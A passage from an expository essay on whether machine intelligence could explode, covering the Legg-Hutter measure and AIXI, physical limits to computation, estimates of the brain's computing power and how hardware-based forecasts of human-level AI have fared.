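where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. The score is therefore an agent's average success over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

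The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but that answer would earn no marks.

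Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. A crude learner that keeps a tally of which actions have worked after each observation scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. On each turn, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its experience so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program that produces something would require a solution to the halting problem. But AIXI's score is still a definite number, so intelligence has a maximum on this measure.

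Computable agents can score as close to the maximum as you like. Leike and Hutter proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) for a version of the measure in which distant rewards count for less. A machine could look up AIXI's first k moves in a table, and if k is large enough, its later moves hardly affect its score. Like Block's table of conversations, this shows that such a machine exists mathematically but doesn't help anyone build one.

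The same paper found a serious problem with the measure, which is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but even 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million. Leike and Hutter describe a language that gives 99.9% of the weight to a world in which AIXI's usual first move leads to zero reward forever, while any other first move leads to full reward. AIXI, designed for the original language, scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. In another language, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest score.

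These languages are contrived, and Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple, natural ones would change the ranking of highly intelligent agents little. However, nobody has found a principled way to decide which languages are natural. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights.

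It's also unclear how much the average over all environments matters to us, since we live in only one of them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with much knowledge about the Earth would do better here than AIXI. If AIXI drove a car, for example, it would begin its first journey without knowing what a road was.

Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would score on their measure. Much of the brain is specialised for processing signals from human senses, so people might do no better in strange environments than some learning algorithms. Since nobody can compute the exact score, Legg and Veness (2011) proposed a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. But without a reliable human score, a maximum doesn't tell us how far above people a machine could score.

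### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the choice of scale

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses games to show what an upper limit on intelligence would mean. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, a child could learn never to lose, and nothing could play better than that. There would be no intelligence explosion in this world, however fast its computers became.

Chess also has a perfect strategy. In principle, a player could find it by working backwards from every possible final position, marking each earlier position as won, lost or drawn. But there are more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so no computer on Earth could do this. Players can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter for a perfect chess player. This seems right, because at one bit per atom, a list of the results would need about 10¹⁹ kilograms, a small fraction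 of the mass of the Moon. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

We could produce a strict singularity merely by changing the scale on which we measure intelligence. Suppose that perfect chess counts as an intelligence of I = 1, and that a program's intelligence rises steadily to 1 over a year, without any explosion. If we measure the program by 1/(1 − I) instead, its score is 10 when I is 0.9, 1,000 when I is 0.999, and infinite at the end of the year, although its moves are exactly the same.

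Hutter finds the original scale more natural, since a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.500. He adds that tiny differences could still matter enormously if agents compete and the winner takes everything, as when a fraction of a second decides a race. So we can't tell how large the consequences would be from whether the score is bounded or infinite.

This makes it hard to know what people mean when they predict a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a human. The philosopher David Thorstad collects such predictions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). One pair of researchers set a minimum target of two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Another prediction is that machine intelligence will grow by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. That is 25 doublings, the result if computing power doubles every two years and is equated with intelligence.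 Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines could have general intelligence close to ours, but he asks what sense of "intelligence" would make claims this large both true and important. Predictions about particular things a machine could do, such as designing a better chip in a week, avoid this difficulty.

### Does running faster make a mind smarter?

A machine that did everything a person can do, but 1,000 times faster, would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. By Chalmers's definition, it would be no more intelligent than a person. Hutter finds that the effect of the speedup depends on what else is running faster.

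If only the agent speeds up, the world seems to slow down. An hour's wait for the result of an experiment would feel like six weeks to a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person. The agent can think for longer about each thing it sees, so its decisions should improve, though there is probably a limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed amount of information. If only the world speeds up, the agent receives more information between decisions, so its decisions are better informed but less carefully considered. If the agent and its world speed up together, every decision stays the same.

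Suppose a society of software minds lives in a simulated world, and engineers keep adding computing power. If the extra power sped up the whole simulation evenly, the minds inside would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. If the speed grew hyperbolically, they could live through an endless future before some fixed date on our calendar without any of them becoming smarter.

Outsiders might not see an intelligence explosion either. For a while they could record what the insiders did and replay it slowly, but they would fall further behind. The insiders would also have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks the same as random noise. Hutter suspects that the process might eventually look to outsiders like an interesting physical phenomenon, with no sign of intelligence.

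The engineers could instead use the extra computing power to run more minds. Each mind would be as clever as before, but the society might invent things faster. Hutter doubts that adding members makes a group's decisions steadily more intelligent. Individuals would become more intelligent only if each mind got more computing power relative to its surroundings and had a program that could use it well.

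Hutter's argument works for a society that keeps to itself. If its minds sent out drug recipes, proofs and factory designs, outsiders would see the results even if nobody could follow how they were produced. He allows for this when he describes an "outward" explosion, in which the insiders turn more and more matter into computers. People would certainly notice that, because they would be competing for the same matter.

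### Do hard problems leave little room above us?

Some critics accept that machines could become smarter than people, but think the problems worth solving are so hard that the extra intelligence would help little. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, have both made versions of this argument based on computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

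If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and people can manage n = 50, a machine with a million times our computing power can manage only n = 70, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If the problem takes n² steps, the same machine can handle problems a thousand times larger than people can. So the argument that computational difficulty limits a machine's advantage over people depends on most important problems taking exponentially many steps.

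*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, disputes nearly every step of the argument that computational complexity limits AI. The argument is that important problems are so hard that the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, and that the slightly larger rewards it earns add up to little in the long run.

The theorems that classify a problem as "hard" are usually about finding the exact best answer in the worst case, which people rarely need to do. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example. Yet mathematicians have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. People can also change a problem to make it easier. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its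 way can follow barcodes on the floor.

The theorems also leave out constant factors. They describe how fast the work grows as problems get larger, but two agents facing the same growth may still differ a thousandfold in speed. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that machines could defeat us with better rules of thumb than evolution gave us, even without perfect solutions to hard problems.

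Small advantages can also add up. At his peak, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, had a rating of about 2882. The program Komodo had a rating of about 3358 in 2016. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If we ignore draws, it would win 94% of single games and 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess is also a hard problem in the technical sense, which didn't stop machines from leaving us behind.

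Gwern gives an example from biology as well. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. It isn't obvious that a cat is ten times as clever as a mouse, so the returns to extra neurons may well diminish. Even so, humans can do things that cats can't, such as travel to the Moon.

These replies refute the claim that complexity theory forbids large advantages, but they don't show that large advantages are possible in every field, so each field has to be assessed separately. Errors in a weather forecast roughly double every couple of days, so measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about three weeks at best. A superintelligence might predict the weather, or a stock market full of other superintelligences, only a little better than we can.

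The AI researcher François Chollet makes a different objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that intelligence is always specialised for a particular body, set of senses, culture and kind of problem. A human brain in an octopus's body, he suggests, would probably not survive for long. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. He thinks our surroundings limit what we achieve more than our brains do, and that most of our problem-solving ability is in our civilisation, including its books, tools and institutions. On this view, a very intelligent machine would still have to wait for experiments, money and other people.

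Chollet is right that a better brain alone may achieve little. The theorem, though, gives worlds of pure noise, where there is nothing to learn, the same weight as any other. Legg and Hutter's weights avoid this by favouring simple environments, and our universe has plenty of patterns. Software can also change its situation more easily than we can, by reading the books, using the tools and running on many computers at once. Chollet's objection is most useful as a warning to compare the machine with our whole civilisation, not with one person as Good's definition does.

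### Results in single fields

Three results from 2025 show what it can mean for a machine to surpass experts.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest gives university teams five hours to solve a set of programming problems. In the 2025 finals, the best of 139 teams solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12 within the same time limit, though outside the official ranking. The models got 11 right at the first attempt and needed nine attempts for the hardest. Each team had three members sharing one computer, whereas OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it used. The contest also illustrates Hutter's point about ceilings, because it can't show how much better a system could do once it has solved all 12 problems.

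In medicine, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases into a test for their paper *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The doctor or program starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each at a price, before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's system was right in about 80% of cases, or 85.5% when the researchers let it spend more. A group of 21 experienced doctors averaged 20% on the cases they tried. But the doctors were generalists facing cases that would normally go to specialists, and they could not use search engines or consult colleagues. The result is therefore strong evidence that the system diagnoses such cases better than a generalist working without help, but much weaker evidence that it does better than a hospital team.

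The third result involves a much smaller margin. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method for multiplying grids of numbers that needs 49 multiplications for two four-by-four grids. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, found a way to do it in 48 if the entries are complex numbers. People had been looking for 56 years, so there may not be much room for improvement. But applying the method to blocks within larger grids compounds the saving. For grids with about a million rows, it needs around 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

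In each case, software outperformed skilled people at a task that requires intelligence, so the human level is not a natural barrier in these fields. None of the results amounts to superintelligence, because each covers only one field.

### What physics allows

Physics limits how much a computer can do with a given amount of energy, matter and space. These limits apply to every design, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

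The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information produces heat. At the smallest scale, the laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so when a computer erases a bit, the information has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

for each bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

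By a rough estimate, AI chips could become some 350,000 times more efficient, or about 18 doublings, before reaching Landauer's limit. A data-centre AI chip does around 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses about a kilowatt. If each operation erases about 1,000 bits, the chip erases 10¹⁸ bits a second. At Landauer's limit, a kilowatt could erase 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second.

A computer can in principle avoid this limit by using steps that lose no information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the output doesn't show which. If the gate also outputs its inputs, no information is lost and the step can be reversed. Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation with reversible steps, which have no minimum heat. In practice, every computer makes errors, and correcting them requires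 erasing bits, which does have a minimum heat.

Hans-Joachim Bremermann conjectured in *Self-Organizing Systems* (1962) that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second for each gram of its mass, including its power supply. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Bremermann's Limit* derives this limit from Einstein's E = mc² and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The modern value is c²/h, where h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second per gram.

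Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle. Lloyd instead uses a later theorem, under which a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a distinguishably different state, where ħ is h/2π. A computer can therefore do at most 2E/πħ operations a second. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, exactly four times c²/h. Splitting the work between many processors doesn't raise the limit, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly.

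Lloyd calls a one-kilogram, one-litre computer at this limit the "ultimate laptop". It would have to convert all of its mass into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion at around 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Lloyd regards a computer made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, as more realistic. It could do about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, but reading out its memory through one fast connection would take thousands of years.

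Memory is limited too. Jacob Bekenstein showed that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, that comes to 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimates that the ultimate laptop could really use only about 2 × 10³¹, because matter reaches Bekenstein's bound only when it collapses into a black hole. A one-kilogram black hole would hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, less than five petabytes, and would evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

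Gravity may lower the speed limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* calculates that the ultimate laptop would be about a thousand times slower than Lloyd's figure if it worked on many things at once, and a billion times slower if it worked on one at a time. For the ordinary-matter computer, the limit falls only from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁹.

The table shows how long it would take to reach these limits, starting from a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second per kilogram, if speed doubled every 18 months.

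| Limit | Operations per second per kilogram | Doublings needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10⁴⁰ | 83 | 125 |
| Bremermann | about 10⁵⁰ | 116 | 174 |
| Ultimate laptop (Lloyd) | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 119 | 178 |

The chip's operations are arithmetic on whole numbers or fractions, each worth perhaps 1,000 of the simple operations that Lloyd counts, so the true gap may be about ten doublings smaller. The last column is not a forecast. Lloyd did a similar calculation from the computers of his day, got 250 years, and called it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

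If the first doubling took 18 months and each one after it took half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series, all 116 doublings would fit into three years. The tenth would take about a day, and the last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, in which light travels less than a thousandth of the width of a proton. Nothing could rebuild a computer in that time, so progress would have to fall behind this schedule long before it reached the limit.

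After that, the only way to get more computing power would be to use more matter. Nothing can spread faster than light, so the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is slower than exponential growth, let alone hyperbolic growth. If matter is spread evenly, a civilisation that had already filled a sphere 1,000 light years in radius would need another 260 years to double its computing power.

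Known physics therefore rules out a strict singularity in computing power. Hutter is slightly more cautious and writes that physics "will likely" prevent one, since some theories taken in isolation would allow infinite computation in finite time. Rescaling the score to 1/(1 − I) doesn't produce a singularity either, because a finite machine that never reaches I = 1 never gets an infinite score.

A singularity in the loose sense, a change too deep to foresee, needs far less. Hutter estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A kilogram of ordinary matter running at a trillionth of its limit would perform 10²⁸, about a trillion times as many, although its computation would have to be almost perfectly reversible to avoid vaporising it. Extra operations make a machine more intelligent only if its program can use them, but physics would allow such a program vastly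 more computation than the brain performs.

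## Does growth in computing power lead to human-level AI?

The amount of computing a dollar buys has been rising for more than a century, and computers are still far below the limits set by physics. Several writers have used this growth to forecast when machines will match the human brain. They often cite Moore's law, which was originally an observation about the number of components on a chip.

### What Moore observed

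In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points showing how many components a chip had held between 1959 and 1964. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the number was doubling every 12 months, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975, which is roughly 64 doubled ten times.

Moore counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. Putting more components on a chip spreads its manufacturing and packaging costs, but beyond some point so many chips are faulty that the cost per component rises. In 1975 he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. In a passage that WikiChip reprints, he noted separately that the cost of each function had fallen several thousand-fold. The popular figure of 18 months comes from his colleague David House, who was talking about chip performance.

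Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, whereas forecasts about AI depend on the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys. The two usually rise together, because smaller transistors are cheaper and for decades were also faster. But better chip design can increase computing per dollar without adding transistors, and the high cost of a new factory can limit it.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, measured computing power per dollar because it can be traced back to before chips existed. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his figures, the speed that $1,000 bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He concluded that the growth was double exponential, and that the chip was the fifth technology to sustain it, after electromechanical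 calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

### The forecast in four steps

The argument from hardware to human-level AI runs as follows:

1. The computing power of an affordable machine doubles about every 18 months.
2. A human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second.)
3. So an affordable machine will match the brain's raw computing power by a date that we can calculate.
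4. Software will not lag far behind, so human-level AI will arrive soon after that date.

If a machine does C operations a second today, the brain does B, and the doubling time is d, the wait is

d × log₂(B/C).

A good desktop processor in 2012 did about 10¹¹ FLOP/s. If speed doubled every 18 months, desktop processors would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 20 years and 10¹⁶ in 25. This fits the timescale Hutter gave that year, when he wrote that optimism about AI rested on a belief that a single computer would match the brain in 20 to 30 years.

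The formula also shows why these forecasters weren't much troubled by uncertainty about the brain. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power as they thought, the predicted date is only five years later.

The fourth step is the hardest to support, and its defenders have given different reasons for it. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued from the record of his own field, robotics. Programs running at a million instructions per second could follow a white line, those running ten times faster could track complex grey patches, and those running a hundred times faster could follow roads. Similarly, programs that read printed text relied on hand-coded rules in the late 1980s, but could learn new typefaces from examples once computers were ten times faster. Moravec concluded that AI improves about as fast as the hardware available to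 its researchers.

Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his view that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". By its reconstruction, he reasoned that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that models of the brain were following close behind. AI Impacts objects that he never turned this into a date to compare with the hardware forecast. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) expected the supercomputers of 2031 to have 10,000 times the brain's raw power, and was "convinced" that theory and software would keep up.

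### How much computing does a brain do?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) covers several ways to estimate this. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts.

The most common method starts from synapses, the connections through which neurons send signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them. Carlsmith assumes that each one receives a signal, or spike, 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second in total. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount. A computer can imitate that with one addition, so imitating the brain's signalling would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He raises the upper end of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to allow for learning and for the more complicated processes that may determine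 when neurons fire.

Kurzweil assumed 10¹⁴ connections in the brain, each performing 200 calculations a second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. His rate is probably too high, at least if each calculation stands for a spike. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

Another way to estimate the computing power needed to simulate the brain is to simulate a piece of brain tissue and scale up the computation. One program that Kurzweil cites imitated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum with about 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10⁴ per neuron. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The result depends heavily on how much detail the simulation includes. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation of the brain,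 and about 4 × 10²⁹ for one that tracked its molecules.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with robot vision programs that do the same job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so it could match the retina with 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. In an earlier estimate, described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. Carlsmith gives these comparisons less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain and may do more than detect edges and movement.

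The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, so a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this method airtight, but thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more operations per second than that.

The table shows how long it would take to get from a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second to some of these figures if speed doubled every 18 months.

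| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Further years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retina scaled up by size (Moravec) | 10¹⁴ | 0 |
| Synapses, learning and firing (Carlsmith) | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | 0–10 |
| Synapses at 200 calculations a second (Kurzweil) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 6 |
| Very detailed simulation (Markram) | 10¹⁸ | 15 |
| Energy limit | 7 × 10²¹ | 34 |
| Random behaviour of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 140 |

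The last figure comes from a 2008 study of brain simulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Taken literally, it would put a simulation out of reach for a very long time. But thinking seems unlikely to depend on so much detail, because the brain's energy supply allows so few irreversible steps.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%. He compares making this estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, though a better engineer might need fewer. He also warns that neuroscience is far from settled and that he isn't a neuroscientist.

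### How the hardware forecasts turned out

The first chip to do 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers arrived about a decade after Hutter's paper. According to data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia's H100 was selling in large numbers by early 2023. Its listed price and performance imply about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, or 2 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. The GB200, which followed in late 2024, reaches 10¹⁶, but only with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values.

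The comparison depends on numerical precision, because "FLOP/s" in 2012 often meant operations on 64-bit numbers, the usual format in scientific computing. An H100 does fewer than 10¹⁴ of these operations a second. But a simulated brain may not need such precise numbers. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for a signal at a synapse, and one study he cites found evidence for at least 4.7 bits.

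So the belief that Hutter reported was too cautious about hardware. It was too cautious partly because AI moved from ordinary processors to chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once, and partly because their designers cut the number of bits. An H100 also costs $26,000 to $30,000, which stretches the idea of an ordinary computer. (Supercomputers had already passed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2011.)

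Moravec predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ instructions a second in the 2020s. He focused on price because he reasoned that nobody would waste a supercomputer on work a person could do. At the average price of the AI chips sold in late 2025, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations a second. That is close for a forecast made 27 years earlier, although instructions and 16-bit operations aren't quite the same and the price covers only the chips.

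Kurzweil's forecast was much further off. *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?* reprints a 2001 reply in which he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a brain by 2020, with the software following around 2030. He put that computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and $1,000 of AI chips in late 2025 provided about 1/200 of it. He had expected computing per dollar to double every year, and then faster still. Epoch AI estimates that it has doubled every 1.7 years for chips sold since 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3). At that rate, it would be the late 2030s before $1,000 bought the computing power he estimated for a brain.

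The delay also affects Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045. As AI Impacts reconstructs his argument, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s. The world would then be spending about $10¹² a year on computers, so each year's production would match the computing power of all living human brains, which he put at 10²⁶ calculations a second. By the mid-2040s, a year's production would be a billion times greater, and he called this the singularity. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, production would not match all human brains until the early 2040s. AI Impacts also asks why a billion should be the crucial multiple, since matching the whole of humanity would presumably be disruptive enough.

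### Where the growth comes from now

Transistors are still shrinking, but more slowly. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Moore's law*, the industry predicted in its 2010 roadmap that transistor counts would double only every three years after 2013. That was about right for Nvidia's largest chips. The P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, and the company's 2024 chips had 104 billion on each piece, a doubling every 2.9 years.

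Moravec recounts that many engineers predicted the end of this progress in the mid-1970s, when the details on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, and that newspapers and magazines did so again in 1996, at about 0.1 micrometres. He expected quantum devices to take over if ordinary transistors failed. Kurzweil thought Moore's law would end by 2019 and that a sixth technology would then continue the trend. Silicon transistors kept improving, though more slowly, and nothing replaced them.

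Chip designers made up much of the difference by using transistors better. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 of 2025 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, for 5.5 times the price after inflation. The GB300 has about 14 times as many transistors, on two pieces of silicon. The remaining factor of about 15 comes mostly from circuits that specialise in the matrix arithmetic AI needs. Designers can't repeat this gain indefinitely, because once nearly the whole chip is devoted to that arithmetic, there is little left to convert.

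Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives these growth rates in late 2026:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

Most of the growth in training comes from spending. Growth rates multiply, so the way to divide up the credit is to compare logarithms:

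log 3.5 / log 5 ≈ 0.78 and log 1.49 / log 5 ≈ 0.25.

About three quarters of the growth in computing power used for training comes from companies spending more, and about a quarter comes from each dollar buying more. These shares are approximate because the underlying figures are rounded and cover different periods. If spending had stayed flat since 2020, cheaper chips would have made training runs about 10 times larger by now, compared with the actual increase of about 10,000 times.

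Better methods add to the gains from more computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012. The price of using a model with a given level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Improvements in chips account for a factor of only about 1.5 a year. The rest must come from smaller and better-trained models, more efficient ways of running them, and perhaps lower profit margins, so the fall in price doesn't measure progress in algorithms alone.

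### Has software kept up?

The oldest objection to the hardware forecast is that even a fast computer needs the right program to reach human-level intelligence. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this, so each made a separate argument about software.

Some evidence now supports the objection. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second. That is more than the figure Carlsmith thought the brain was unlikely to exceed. If human-level AI required only raw speed, this one data centre would be fast enough on all but the highest estimates.

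Carlsmith's version of the objection is that training a program can take far more computation than running it. An image-recognition program called ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. A computer that could run a human-level program might therefore be far too weak to train one. The hardware forecast, as Hutter stated it, covers only running the program. Moravec's prediction was closer to what happened. He expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning once and copy the results into every robot.

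Training also weakens the objection because it turns computing power into software. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss, a measure of its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used to train it. Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by 11%, and 10,000 times as much cuts it by 37%. With these seemingly small reductions, models went from writing passable paragraphs to solving problems that stump most experts, as in the programming contest and the medical cases described earlier. People did not write the rules that these systems follow, and could not have done so by hand.

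The history of the field also gives Moravec some support. The program that transformed image recognition in 2012 used a kind of neural network and a training method that both dated from the 1980s. The main changes since then were faster chips and more labelled photographs.

But the evidence so far doesn't show that enough computing power automatically leads to human-level software. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would do about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. On that estimate, training Grok 4 took about as much computation as 500 people do while growing up and learning a profession, yet Grok 4 was still less reliable than one of those people at many long or unfamiliar tasks. Either the brain does much more computation than Carlsmith thinks, or it learns far more from each operation than current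 methods do. Evolution may also have built in some of what a model has to learn during training, in which case a person's first 30 years are the wrong comparison.

New ideas have mattered too. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of the "reasoning" models, which train by working through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability, and since that release the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way. Reasoning models use more computation when they answer, but that computation was available earlier, and it took a new training method to make good use of it.

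Hardware and software are also hard to separate as causes. Researchers with more chips can try more ideas, so some of the improvement in algorithms is an indirect result of better hardware, and some ideas work only at a large scale. It is therefore plausible that Moravec was right that more computing power leads to more capable AI, even though nobody can use this to predict a date. Kurzweil's date for software, 2029, hasn't arrived yet. He bet that by then a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet requires two-hour interviews, which are a much harder test.

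Software seems to have lagged behind hardware, though step 4's "not far behind" is too vague to refute. The lag is at least three and a half years if 10¹⁵ is the right figure for the brain, and otherwise its length is unknown. But the critics who thought faster computers would make little difference to AI have been less accurate than the forecasters.

### Power, memory and money

If progress depends on ever larger training runs, it matters how long they can keep growing. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* warned in the 1990s that Moore's law was a poor guide beyond about fifteen years, and that longer forecasts would have to consider what is physically feasible. The tightest limits on AI today are electricity, memory and money.

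*Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) discusses a calculation that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, around a trillion times the brain's own consumption, and that closing the gap would take 40 doublings in energy efficiency, or 120 years. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 700 watts. If it is anywhere near fast enough to match a brain, the calculation overestimated the power needed by a factor of about ten billion. However, the chip still uses about 35 times as much power as a brain, and companies run hundreds of thousands of chips at once. The largest data centres now approach a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take around two years to build. If the largest one doubled its consumption every year, within about nine years it would use as much electricity as the whole United States does today.

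Computer memory is further from the brain's level than computer speed is. Moravec estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses, at one byte each, store 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take 1,250 of them to hold that much. Carlsmith reports that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of the human brain, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated brain's wiring at every step.

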